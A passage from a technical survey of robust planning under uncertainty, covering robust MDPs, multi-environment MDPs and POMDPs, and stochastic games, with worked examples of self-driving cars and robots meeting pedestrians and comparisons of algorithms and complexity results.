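The extra computation is modest. In Iyengar (2002), *Robust dynamic programming*, random problems with 500 states and ten actions took about 150 rounds with or without uncertainty, and the robust version took a little under twice as long. Iyengar also tested random problems of choosing when to stop and collect a reward. With sets built at 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimates were exactly right, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few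 critical states. He calls these experiments preliminary, and results on random problems are little guide to how much performance a cautious policy would lose on a road.

*Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications* (Wolff, Topcu and Murray, 2012) combines robust dynamic programming with temporal logic for general sets of transition probabilities, whereas Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli used a finite list of chains. It too forms the product with an automaton, then converts that product into a stochastic shortest path problem, a standard form in which the agent tries to reach a target at the lowest expected cost. The resulting policy comes within a chosen error ε of the best worst-case probability. The running time is that of the ordinary problem times a factor proportional to log(1/ε), so tightening the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it.

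### Results for rectangular sets

Once the agent has settled on a memoryless policy, nature faces an MDP of its own, in which the actions are the distributions it may pick and the aim is to make the agent fail. In an MDP, no policy does better than the best memoryless deterministic one. For nature, such a policy consists of one distribution for each state and action, which is one fixed model. Nature therefore gains nothing by changing models at every step against an agent without memory.

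Iyengar proved this equality between static and dynamic uncertainty for discounted reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ below 1. The result requires a set that is rectangular over states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. It does not require convexity, which earlier work had assumed.

Evaluating a given memoryless policy is tractable for the same reason, since it amounts to solving nature's MDP. Suilen and colleagues give the conditions, which go back to Wiesemann and others. For discounted reward, evaluation takes polynomial time if the set is rectangular and convex. If the set is not convex, evaluation is NP-hard in general, because even the minimum at a single state may be hard to find. A short list of distributions, such as the two pedestrian chains, is not convex either, but its minimum is easy to find because the algorithm can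 try every entry.

The agent usually needs neither memory nor randomness. Iyengar proved that memoryless deterministic policies suffice for discounted reward when the uncertainty sets are rectangular over states and actions, whether or not they are convex. If the task has a deadline, the policy must also depend on the time left. A car with ten steps to reach the end of the road may have to drive differently in the ninth step than in the second.

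Randomness becomes useful under a weaker form of rectangularity, in which nature's choices in different states are independent but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Suilen and colleagues give an example with an unknown x between 0.1 and 0.9, where the expected reward is 100 − 50x for action a and 50 + 50x for action b. If nature sees the action before it sets x, it picks 0.9 against a and 0.1 against b, so the agent's expected reward is 55 either way. If nature must set x without seeing the action, the agent can choose between a and b with a fair coin and expect 75 whatever x is. A deterministic policy would still guarantee an expected reward of only 55. For convex uncertainty sets with this weaker rectangularity, memoryless policies remain sufficient, but they may have to be randomised.

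The right version for the crossing depends on what the pedestrian can see. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb at the same instant as the driver presses the pedal cannot react to the driver's action. An analysis in which nature's choice can depend on that action is then too pessimistic, though still safe.

If nature has to keep to one model and the uncertainty set is rectangular over states and actions, memory cannot raise the max-min value. Nature can fix the model that is worst everywhere at once, and against one fixed MDP a policy with memory does no better than the best memoryless one. Memory can still help when the true model is milder than this worst case, because the agent can learn this and adjust. Iyengar points out that an agent facing a fixed model should not confine itself to memoryless policies.

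### Loops, ties and stopping

The probability of reaching a target is not discounted, so a run may cycle through the same states for ever without lowering the computed value. A simplified version of the crossing, with invented numbers, shows the problem this can cause. The car is near a pedestrian on the pavement and can either go or wait.

- If it goes, it succeeds for certain under the staying chain and with probability 0.9 under the crossing chain.
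- If it waits, the crossing chain takes the pedestrian safely across with probability 0.6, after which success is certain, and otherwise nothing changes. Under the staying chain, nothing changes at all.

The value V of this state must satisfy

V = max(0.9, min(0.6 + 0.4V, V)).

Robust value iteration starts from 0, reaches the correct value of 0.9 in the first round and stays there. But at V = 0.9, waiting appears to be worth min(0.96, 0.9) = 0.9, the same as going. A policy that chose to wait would wait for ever if the pedestrian stayed, so its worst-case value would be 0. For ordinary MDPs, Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli break ties by choosing an action that may bring the run one step closer to the target. In the robust case, the action must make that step possible under every model nature could pick, which rules out waiting here.

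The equation also has many solutions, every V from 0.9 to 1, so an iteration that started from 1 and worked down would stay at 1. This matters because a good stopping rule needs an upper bound as well as a lower one. Many programs instead stop when the values hardly change between rounds, and that rule can fail badly. Suppose a robot reaches its target with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually gets there with probability 1, but the second round raises the value only from 0.001 to just under 0.002. A program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would therefore report about 0.002.

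An error in this direction is safe, though it makes the designer reject a good policy. But if the designer computes the probability of a collision the same way, stopping while the value is still climbing understates the risk. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for standard value iteration until about a decade earlier. The remedy is to compute upper and lower bounds and stop when they are close enough. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) applied this remedy to robust MDPs and found that two existing tools for interval MDPs, PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, still used unsound rules.

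In theory, one can write a robust MDP as a stochastic game in which nature has one action for each corner of the set of allowed distributions. But intervals on many next states can produce exponentially many corners, so the game soon becomes too large to write out. The sorting procedure finds the worst corner without listing the others, which let their program solve models with a million states in under a minute.

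Their strongest guarantees assume that the designer knows which next states are possible and is unsure only of their probabilities. The assumption matters because of loops. A robot that leaves a loop with a probability between 0.01 and 0.2 at each step is certain to get out eventually. If the lower bound is 0, the robot may never leave, and the worst-case probability of getting out falls from 1 to 0. Real data often produce a lower bound of 0. For example, the interval for a pedestrian who was never seen to cross in 100 observations ran from 0 to 0.036. The two chains at the crossing also violate the assumption, because only one of them ever enters the road. Even without the assumption, the method of Meggendorfer and colleagues has a sound stopping rule for sets with finitely many corners when the agent maximises its chance of reaching a target.

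### The crossing, solved for the average and for the worst case

Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli solved the nine-cell crossing for both objectives. For the average objective, the car maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each of the two chains, and the calculation weights the chains by these probabilities. The belief that the pedestrian will stay rises by 0.1 with every step they spend on their own side, up to a ceiling of 0.8, and drops to 0 when they enter the road. The paper gives different initial beliefs in its text and its formula, so the averaged figure is hard to reproduce exactly.

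The worst-case calculation requires only a list of the chains that are still possible, not these numbers. Both chains are possible while the pedestrian is on the pavement, and only the crossing chain is possible afterwards.

| | Average over the belief | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of success | 0.9454 | 0.9033 |
| States in the product | 53 | 53 |
| Total computing time | 3.17 seconds | 3.44 seconds |
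| Arrival in one simulated run | after 7 steps | after 5 steps |

The worst-case policy narrowly meets a threshold of 0.9. The averaging policy's 0.9454 is an average that depends on the belief being right, while the worst-case policy's 0.9033 is a lower bound for every sequence of choices that nature can make between the two chains. The gap of about four percentage points therefore does not measure what is lost by planning for the worst case. Since each policy is the best by its own measure, the averaging policy's worst-case value cannot exceed 0.9033, and the worst-case policy's average cannot exceed 0.9454. A designer would need those two values to measure the loss, but the paper reports neither.

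The worst-case policy is slightly more aggressive than the averaging policy, though one might expect the opposite. The averaging policy can achieve its best value by braking until the pedestrian has crossed or the car is no longer behind them, and only then accelerating. The worst-case policy accelerates in those situations too, but also when the car is in c0 and the pedestrian in c3, and when the car is in c2 and the pedestrian in c5.

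The reason is that waiting achieves more in the averaged model than in the worst case. The averaging car is never more than 80 per cent sure that the pedestrian will stay, so at every step it counts on some chance that they will cross. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli remark that, over an unlimited number of steps, the pedestrian in this model eventually crosses with probability 1. The specification sets no deadline, so the car may as well wait. In the worst case, nature can keep the pedestrian on the pavement for as long as the car holds back and switch to the crossing chain when the car moves. Waiting then gains little, so the car does better to go when its position is fairly favourable.

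The go-or-wait example works the same way. If the crossing chain has a weight of at least 20 per cent, the pedestrian has at least a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of getting across during each wait. Waiting therefore eventually succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.9 for going. Waiting for ever guarantees nothing against nature, whereas going still guarantees 0.9. The contrast is weaker in the full example because a braking car still rolls forward one time in ten.

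A variant that Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli tried supports this explanation. When they allowed the belief that the pedestrian would stay to reach complete certainty, the averaging policy accelerated at that point as well. It had waited because the belief was capped at 0.8, which was a modelling choice. A deadline would probably have changed its behaviour too.

The simulated runs illustrate the two policies but do not measure the difference between them. The averaging car braked for three steps and then accelerated for four. The worst-case car braked for two steps and accelerated for three, but it needed one fewer step of acceleration only because it happened to roll forward while braking.

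### What the independence assumption costs

In the go-or-wait example, nature uses the staying chain against a car that waits and the crossing chain against a car that goes, but a pedestrian with one fixed intention cannot follow both. If the car waited three steps and then went, it would fail only with a pedestrian who meant to cross, had not done so in those three steps and then stepped out at the wrong moment. The probability of that is 0.4³ × 0.1, or 0.0064, so the policy would succeed with probability over 0.99, whereas the rectangular analysis guarantees only 0.9.

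Treating the uncertainty at each step as independent can make a worst-case estimate too pessimistic, even when no state recurs. Iyengar adapts an example from economics in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later names its colour. The probability of red is one third. If the number of blue balls is only known to lie between 15 and 45, a rectangular calculation finds the worst case separately for each of the two steps. The chance that the ball is not green is lowest with 15 blue balls, at 45/90 = 0.5. The chance that a ball known not to be green is red is lowest with 45 blue balls, at 30/75 = 0.4. The product is 0.2, well below the true value, because the two steps assume different numbers of blue balls.

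Such pessimism is more reasonable when the world changes quickly relative to how often the agent returns to the same state. In Iyengar's example of road traffic, the delays at a junction may well have changed by the time a driver returns, so independent choices are a fair description. In his contrasting example, a data network returns to the same node so quickly that the delays there have probably stayed the same. By that test, if a car meets a different pedestrian on every trip, independence is a more reasonable assumption between trips than between consecutive steps of one encounter.

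Designers often accept the pessimism because the alternative is much harder to compute. In *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Badings and Abate (2025) study a vehicle whose position, heading and speed vary continuously, and whose steering response and drag are known only to within intervals. They replace the vehicle with a finite model and require that nature can match, in the finite model, anything it can do to the real vehicle, so that a guarantee computed for the model also holds for the vehicle. Their analysis lets nature choose new values for steering response and drag at every step. They acknowledge that this is conservative, since a real vehicle's steering response does not change from one moment to the next. Treating the two values as fixed but unknown, however, would make the problem partially observable and drastically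 harder to solve.

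## What changes if the other agent has one fixed, unknown type?

A fixed, unknown type makes the computation harder than a type that may change at every step, but it often describes people better. Someone in a hurry now will usually still be in a hurry two seconds later. A multi-environment MDP models this case as a finite list of MDPs, called environments. One of them is true throughout, but the agent does not know which.

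*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018; first presented in 2014) defined the model and illustrated it with medical guidelines. Doctors may need one course of treatment for two populations of patients who respond differently but whom no test can tell apart. The treatment has to succeed with probability at least α₁ in one population and α₂ in the other, where α₁ and α₂ may differ.

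The other agent's type sets the probabilities in every state for the whole run, so the uncertainty is static and usually not rectangular. Raskin and Sankur consider guarantees that treat each step as independent too pessimistic, because such guarantees ignore what the agent can learn from the run so far.

### A robot that tests the person first

Suppose a delivery robot meets a person in a corridor. It inches forward three times and watches whether the person steps back. A yielding person steps back with probability 0.9 each time and an unyielding one with probability 0.1, independently of their earlier responses. The robot then either crosses in front of the person, which succeeds only if they are yielding, or goes round, which succeeds only if they are unyielding.

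Without the three nudges, the robot would have nothing to go on, and the best it could guarantee would be 0.5, by tossing a coin. With them, it can follow the majority of the responses and cross if the person stepped back at least twice. With a yielding person, this succeeds with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

The calculation is the same for an unyielding person, who is as likely to stand still as a yielding person is to step back, so the worst-case value is 0.972.

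No policy has a better worst case than the majority rule. If a fair coin decides the person's type, the policy with the best average acts on the likelier type after every sequence of responses. This is the majority rule, and its average is 0.972. A policy's worst case is never above its average, so no policy can have a worst case above 0.972.

The majority rule needs memory because the robot has to count responses. A robot that reacted only to the latest response would succeed with probability 0.9. Two nudges are no better than one, because two conflicting responses don't favour either type, but five nudges raise the probability to 0.991. The robot needs more nudges when the types are more similar. If they stepped back with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, three nudges would give only 0.648, and the robot would need about 90 to reach 0.972.

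The designer may want to treat the two mistakes differently, since a wrong crossing could hurt someone and a wrong detour only wastes time. A robot that crosses only if the person stepped back all three times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 if the person is unyielding and 0.729 if the person is yielding. This rule meets thresholds of 0.99 for the unyielding type and 0.7 for the yielding type, but the majority rule does not meet the 0.99 threshold.

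The nudges are useful only because the type is fixed. If nature can change the type after seeing the robot's last action, it makes the person unyielding whenever the robot crosses and yielding whenever the robot goes round, so the robot always fails. If nature has to choose without seeing that action, the robot can toss a coin and succeed half the time. It cannot do better, because nature can also choose the type by coin toss, and the person's earlier responses are then no evidence of that type.

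| What nature may do | Highest probability the robot can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Pick one type and keep it | 0.972 |
| Change the type without seeing the last action | 0.5 |
| Change the type after seeing the last action | 0 |

The guarantee of 0.972 depends on each person keeping to one type. If someone steps back three times while finishing a phone call and then walks on, they match neither environment, and the robot would cross in front of them.

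### Certainty and near-certainty

More nudges bring the robot's success rate arbitrarily close to 1, but never to 1 itself, because an unyielding person might step back every time. In other problems the agent can reach exactly 1. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two card games.

In one game, a card is missing from a standard pack of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, and then has one guess at the missing card. The player can keep looking until 51 different cards have turned up, which takes about 230 looks on average, and then name the remaining one. It is possible that one of the 51 cards never turns up, but this has probability 0, so the policy wins with probability 1.

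In the other game, the pack has 53 cards, with one card included twice, and the player has to name the duplicate. The best approach is to look many times and name the card that turned up most often. More looks make a mistake less likely, but after any finite number of them a wrong card may still have turned up most often, so the probability of naming the right card can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

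In the missing-card game, seeing the seven of clubs permanently rules out the environment where that card is missing. In the duplicate-card game, seeing it repeatedly makes it more likely to be the duplicate but doesn't rule out any environment.

Observations that can prove only one of the types may not be enough to rule out failure. In the go-or-wait example, a pedestrian who crosses has revealed their type, but one who is still on the pavement may be either type. The car has to go eventually, in case the pedestrian never crosses, and however long it waits, there is some chance that it goes too soon and fails. That chance was 0.0064 after three waits and shrinks towards 0 with more, so the max-min value is 1, although no policy attains it.

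### How hard the policy is to find

Chatterjee and colleagues study parity objectives, a general format for specifications on infinite runs. These objectives can express reaching a target, staying safe or visiting the kitchen infinitely often. Their algorithm decides whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 by eliminating environments step by step.

1. It looks for revealing transitions, which are possible in some environments but not in others. For each one, it solves the smaller problem that contains only the environments where the transition is possible, and marks the transition as won or lost. When one environment is left, the problem is an ordinary MDP.
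2. The remaining transitions are possible in every environment. The algorithm finds the states from which the agent could win with probability 1 in each environment if it knew which one it was in. It keeps the states that are on all these lists and from which the agent can avoid leaving them, and repeats the step until nothing changes.

From the remaining states, the agent can try the winning policy for each environment in turn. It follows each policy for a while and cycles through the list until it reaches a region where the current policy wins for good. A wrong attempt does no lasting harm, because the run never leaves the safe states.

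Each subset of the environments may require solving a separate, smaller problem, so each additional environment can double the work. For a fixed number of environments, the running time is polynomial. Only which transitions are possible matters here, not their exact probabilities, so two environments with the same possible transitions count as one.

The environments' probabilities do matter when the agent only has to succeed with probability close to 1, because it can then tell environments apart by sampling, as in the game with the duplicate card. For two environments, Raskin and Sankur bound the memory needed to succeed with probability 1 − ε by a multiple of log(1/ε)/η². Here η is the smallest non-zero difference between corresponding probabilities in the two environments. Halving η therefore quadruples the bound, while making ε much smaller raises it only a little.

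The table compares these results with those for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent's observations may not reveal the current state. The POMDP column covers the task of reaching a target.

| Question | Two environments | Any number of environments | POMDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent succeed with probability 1? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it come arbitrarily close to 1? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
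| Can it guarantee a given threshold, within a small error? | NP-hard, solvable in double exponential space | Solvable in double exponential space | Undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem correctly.

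A designer who insists on 0.9 for every pedestrian must solve the problem in the last row. Raskin and Sankur proved that this problem is NP-hard even for two environments whose only loops are at states that a run cannot leave, so the linear programs that solve a single MDP do not extend to it. If the designer fixes the size of the policy's memory, the problem becomes a system of quadratic equations, which a computer can solve in polynomial space.

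The proof in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows intuitively why complexity jumps from two environments to many. It builds on a classic proof about POMDPs, in which the agent and chance take turns setting the variables of a logical formula made up of many clauses. The run then checks a single clause, and the agent does not know which. To be sure of success, the agent has to make every clause true whatever values chance picks, and deciding whether it can do so is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The multi-environment version has one environment for each clause, so an agent that does not know its environment does not know which clause will be checked.

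*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) extends the hardness result from reaching a target with probability 1 to staying safe and to visiting states infinitely often. Deciding whether the agent can succeed with some positive probability is much easier, because if a suitable policy exists for each environment separately, the agent can pick one of these policies at random.

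### Coin tosses and unlimited memory

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the agent never needs to randomise to succeed with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. It may need to randomise to meet a lower threshold, as with the robot that has no chance to nudge. Tossing a coin between the best action for each environment can be worse than tossing one between other actions. In an example in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, a coin toss between the best action for one starting state and the best for the other guarantees 0.5, while a coin toss between two actions that are not best for either state guarantees 0.75.

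For tasks with a deadline, the same paper shows that an agent facing n possible environments can achieve the max-min value by choosing at random among at most n deterministic policies before the run begins. The proof treats each deterministic policy as a point whose n coordinates are its values in the n environments. Randomising between policies gives the points in between, and Carathéodory's theorem limits how many of the original points are needed. With two types of pedestrian, for example, the agent needs at most two deterministic policies and a biased coin to choose between them.

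The best policy may need infinite memory. Suppose a door opens at a random moment and the robot must then act at once, so it cannot choose how many times to inch forward first. The best rule is still to follow the majority of the responses, but the wait has no upper limit, so the robot may have to keep an arbitrarily large count. Raskin and Sankur prove, for an example of this kind, that no policy with finite memory matches the best one with infinite memory. The practical loss is small, because a policy with enough finite memory can come as close to the best one as the designer wants.

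Restricting the memory can even make the policy harder to find. Bovy and colleagues consider an agent that gets no informative observations and has to act until a deadline. If there are n environments and the agent has at least n memory states, the problem is NP-complete. The agent can choose one of n plans at random at the start, remember which one it chose and follow it. With only n/2 memory states, for example, it can't remember every plan it might choose, so it has to make some of its random choices independently at different steps. Finding the best policy is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem at least as hard as any in NP.

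### Is a hidden type a hidden state?

Researchers disagree about whether multi-environment MDPs are a special case of POMDPs. Raskin and Sankur describe them as a special class, and Suilen and colleagues explain the construction, in which each environment has its own copy of the state space and the agent observes its state but not which copy it is in. The type of the person in the corridor then becomes a hidden part of the state that never changes.

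Chatterjee and colleagues reject this reading because a POMDP starts from a known probability distribution over states, while in a multi-environment MDP an opponent picks the environment, which a POMDP cannot express. They add that deterministic policies always suffice in POMDPs but not in multi-environment MDPs, so multi-environment MDPs cannot be a special case of POMDPs. Bovy and colleagues agree, because the definition of a multi-environment model includes no distribution over the environments.

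The two camps are answering different questions. If the designer only asks whether a policy can succeed with probability 1, the copying construction gives the right answer for any nonzero weights, because an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if every one of them does. For a threshold such as 0.9 it may not, because the POMDP measures average success over the environments instead of the worst case. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) uses "prior semantics" for the version where the designer supplies a probability for each environment, and "universal semantics" for the version where the policy has to work in all of them.

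A theorem from game theory connects the two versions. For tasks with a deadline, Bovy and colleagues use the equation

max over π of min over i of Vᵢ(π) = min over w of max over π of Σ wᵢ Vᵢ(π).

Here Vᵢ(π) is the value of policy π in environment i, and the weights w add up to 1. The left side is the max-min value. The right side is the value of the POMDP with the weights least favourable to the agent.

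Solving that POMDP gives the correct value but not necessarily a robust policy. For the robot that cannot nudge, the least favourable weights are one half each, and the best average is 0.5. Always crossing achieves this average but fails with every unyielding person. The agent still has to find the right mixture of the policies that are optimal for those weights, here the coin toss.

### Algorithms for hidden models

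A robot with imperfect sensors may not know the person's type or exact location. This situation can be modelled as a list of POMDPs, called a multi-environment POMDP or a hidden-model POMDP. Two recent methods compute near-exact or exact policies for these models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) presents the first, motivated by the example of protecting an endangered bird when experts may disagree about parts of the model. The method turns the list into a single POMDP in which an opponent picks the starting distribution. It then combines a standard POMDP method, which narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the value, with a linear program that finds the worst starting distribution.

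*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* offers an exact alternative for tasks with a deadline. Its algorithm works backwards from the deadline, records what each partial policy achieves in every environment, and discards a policy if another does at least as well in all of them. On a navigation problem with 48 states, two environments and a deadline of two steps, it took 0.02 seconds, while the method of Bovy and colleagues took 304 seconds. It also solved a problem with 574 states, 35 environments and five steps in 13 minutes, whereas the older method timed out after an hour. The longest deadline it solved was seven steps, which is too short for the car that has ten steps to reach the end of its road.

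Larger problems require giving up the guarantee that the policy is the best possible. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that starts with a controller that has a few memory states. The algorithm repeatedly uses a verification tool to find the model in which the controller does worst, then adjusts the controller's probabilities to improve it in that model. The tool merges the transitions that the models share, so it doesn't have to check the models one by one. Improving the controller in one model can make it worse in another, so the algorithm keeps the best controller it has found.

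In a small example, an agent has to get past an obstacle that may be in any of three places. Each policy designed for just one place hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two cases. The robust policy uses two memory states to work out where the obstacle is, and has at most about a 2 per cent chance of hitting it in each of the three cases.

The largest benchmark had about 131,000 models with 737 states each. The best competing method's worst-case value was 36 per cent lower than the new method's, but the competing methods had trained on only ten randomly chosen models because they could not handle the full set. When the new method also trained on ten models, it came within 9 per cent of its result on the full set, so most of its lead did not come from training on more models. On another benchmark, with 1,600 models, an hour of training on ten of them gave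 a better worst-case value than an hour on all of them.

Each adjustment of the controller requires a calculation over the whole state space, which becomes too slow for large models. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a neural network on simulated runs. Nobody can compute the network's value exactly, so they extract a small controller that imitates the network and verify it against the full list. They add the worst model they find to the training set for the next round. The table compares the typical worst-case results of the two methods over ten runs of an hour each. Higher values are better, and the drone's values are probabilities of reaching its goal.

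| Benchmark | Models | States in the largest model | Galesloot and colleagues | Hudák and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299 | 295 |
| Obstacles | 12,000 | 380 | −205 | −218 |
| Drone | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,114 | −87 |

The older method is still slightly better on small models but much worse on large ones. On the drone and moving-obstacle problems, Hudák and colleagues had to limit it to a single memory state, because otherwise it could not complete one round in the hour. They left out the benchmark with 131,000 models, so their results do not show how well the neural method performs with that many.

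Extracting the controller can also reduce performance. On one of the larger problems, the gap between the network and its controller widened as the network improved, which the researchers traced to the controller's limited memory. The verified figures are still true worst-case values for the controllers over every model on the list. A designer who required 0.9 from the drone would have to reject a controller that achieves 0.59, but could not conclude that 0.9 is impossible, because neither method gives an upper bound on how well any policy could do.

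## What if the other agent chooses its own policy?

A person with a fixed type behaves according to that type whatever the robot plans to do, but many people respond to what they see. A driver at a junction, for example, may pull out if an approaching car is slowing down and wait if it is not. If the designer cannot predict how the driver will respond, one option is to list the driver's possible actions and prepare for every policy that chooses among them.

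The aim is then a policy π that achieves

max over π of min over σ of Pr(φ | π, σ),

where σ ranges over the other agent's policies. This is the max-min value again, with policies in place of models. The two are closely related, because fixing σ leaves the agent with an MDP. But σ can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, so the set is much larger than a list of types.

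Watching the other agent is pointless here, as it is when the agent's type can change at every step. A driver who has given way three times may be following a policy of giving way three times and then pulling out.

### Taking turns or moving at once

The model is now a stochastic game, which may be turn-based or concurrent. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who sees the state and picks the action. In a concurrent game, both players choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice, and the pair of actions determines the probabilities of the next state. A course on the PRISM website gives examples of both, including a turn-based game between a surveillance drone and its human operator.

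Value iteration needs only a small change for turn-based games. It takes the maximum over actions in the agent's states and the minimum in the other agent's states. If the agent is trying to maximise the probability of reaching a target and the other agent is trying to minimise it, neither needs memory or randomness to play optimally.

In both kinds of game, if the number of states and actions is finite, the order of max and min does not matter:

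max over π of min over σ of Pr(φ | π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of Pr(φ | π, σ).

The agent therefore loses nothing by announcing its policy in advance. In concurrent games, however, this holds only if the players may randomise. (Strictly, max and min should be supremum and infimum there, because the best policy may not exist.)

### One simultaneous choice

Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor, and each steps to the window side or the wall side at the same moment. The robot gets past if they choose different sides. If they choose the same side, its chance of getting past depends on how much room there is.

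| | Person takes window side | Person takes wall side |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes window side | 0.2 | 1 |
| Robot takes wall side | 1 | 0.4 |

A robot that always takes the same side can guarantee at most 0.4, by choosing the wall. But if the person always took the same side and the robot knew which, the robot would always get past. So with fixed choices, the max-min is 0.4 and the min-max is 1.

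Randomising closes this gap. Let the robot take the window side with probability p. It succeeds with probability 0.2p + (1 − p) if the person takes the window side, and p + 0.4(1 − p) if the person takes the wall side. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal:

1 − 0.8p = 0.4 + 0.6p, so p = 3/7.

Both are then 23/35, or about 0.66. The person can limit the robot to this figure by also taking the window side with probability 3/7, so no robot policy guarantees more.

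With more actions, the same calculation becomes a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. For the corridor, with p₁ and p₂ as the probabilities of the robot's two actions, it is

maximise v subject to
0.2p₁ + p₂ ≥ v,
p₁ + 0.4p₂ ≥ v,
p₁ + p₂ = 1, and p₁, p₂ ≥ 0.

There is one inequality for each action the person might take. The solution gives the guaranteed value v and the probability with which the robot should take each of its actions.

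Value iteration for a concurrent game solves one such program for each state in every round. The entry for actions a and b is the expected value of the next state, Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′), and the solution v becomes the new V(s). *PRISM-games*, the version of PRISM for games, solves these programs with a standard linear-programming library, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022).

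The guarantee of 0.66 still holds if the person learns the number 3/7, but not if they see which side the robot has picked before choosing their own. A person who always blocked the robot would then cut its probability of success to 3/7 × 0.2 + 4/7 × 0.4, or about 0.31. The robot would do better by always taking the wall side, which would succeed with probability 0.4.

### Games that repeat

In a concurrent game with no deadline, there may be no best policy. Suppose a robot wants to leave a doorway, and a cyclist up the path chooses when to ride past, which they will do only once. At each step, the robot goes or stays and the cyclist rides or waits. The robot fails if it goes as the cyclist rides. It succeeds if it goes while the cyclist waits, or if it stays while the cyclist rides past and leaves the path clear. If it stays and the cyclist waits, both choose again.

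A robot that goes with probability 0.01 at each step succeeds with probability at least 0.99. If the cyclist rides, there is at most a 1 per cent chance of a collision, and if the cyclist waits for ever, the robot eventually gets through. Lowering the robot's probability of going at each step brings the guarantee closer to 1, but a robot that never goes has no guarantee of success, because the cyclist may never ride. The max-min value is therefore 1, but no policy attains it.

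Value iteration approaches this value slowly. Starting from 0, it reaches k/(k + 1) after k rounds. A program that stopped when the change fell below 0.001 would stop after 32 rounds and report 0.97. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule for such games, using an upper bound that also converges to the true value. The paper leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

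Turn-based games avoid the problem of unattainable values, but they are harder to solve in theory than MDPs. The linear program that solves an MDP in polynomial time does not carry over to them. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that a recent OpenAI preprint gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for a class of games that includes reaching a target. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so the algorithm is slower than any polynomial one but much faster than an exponential one. Lu, Xiao and Fang give a polynomial algorithm for games with a fixed number of chance states, but this helps little at the crossing, where nearly every move the car makes involves chance.

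### What the other agent can see

When nature is the other player, it also matters whether it sees the agent's action before choosing. The corridor game has the same structure as the example from Suilen and colleagues in which an unknown x set the expected rewards of two actions.

| | Nature sets x = 0.1 | Nature sets x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes action a | 95 | 55 |
| Agent takes action b | 55 | 95 |

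As before, the agent can guarantee 55 if nature sees its action and 75 if not. It cannot guarantee more than 75, because nature can set x to 0.5. Suilen and colleagues explain how to write both versions as games. If nature sees the action, the game is turn-based, with an extra state for each state-action pair where nature makes its move. If the action is hidden, the game has to be concurrent or partially observable.

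Whether a person can respond to the agent's action within the same time step depends partly on how long the step lasts. A pedestrian can see a car brake and respond within a two-second step, but if steps last a tenth of a second, they can respond only in a later one. A designer who is unsure can model the other agent as moving second, which is safe but can make the guaranteed value much too low. The PRISM course, for example, describes the turn-based version of a game between investors and a futures market as too pessimistic because its adversary is unrealistic.

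### A walking human as the other player

An opponent can control only part of what the person does. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a model learned from data determines most of the human's behaviour, and an opponent chooses only what the model leaves unspecified.

The modelled human walks along a pavement, trying to follow a line of waypoints, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. The model comes from earlier research on how people divide their attention while walking. For each aim and each movement (left, straight on or right), a Q-table gives a score that depends on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. Each aim has a weight for how much the person cares about it, and adding the weighted scores gives a total for each movement. The softmax formula for a noisily rational person turns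 these totals into probabilities. Its parameter here is the temperature, 1/β, so a higher temperature makes the person more erratic.

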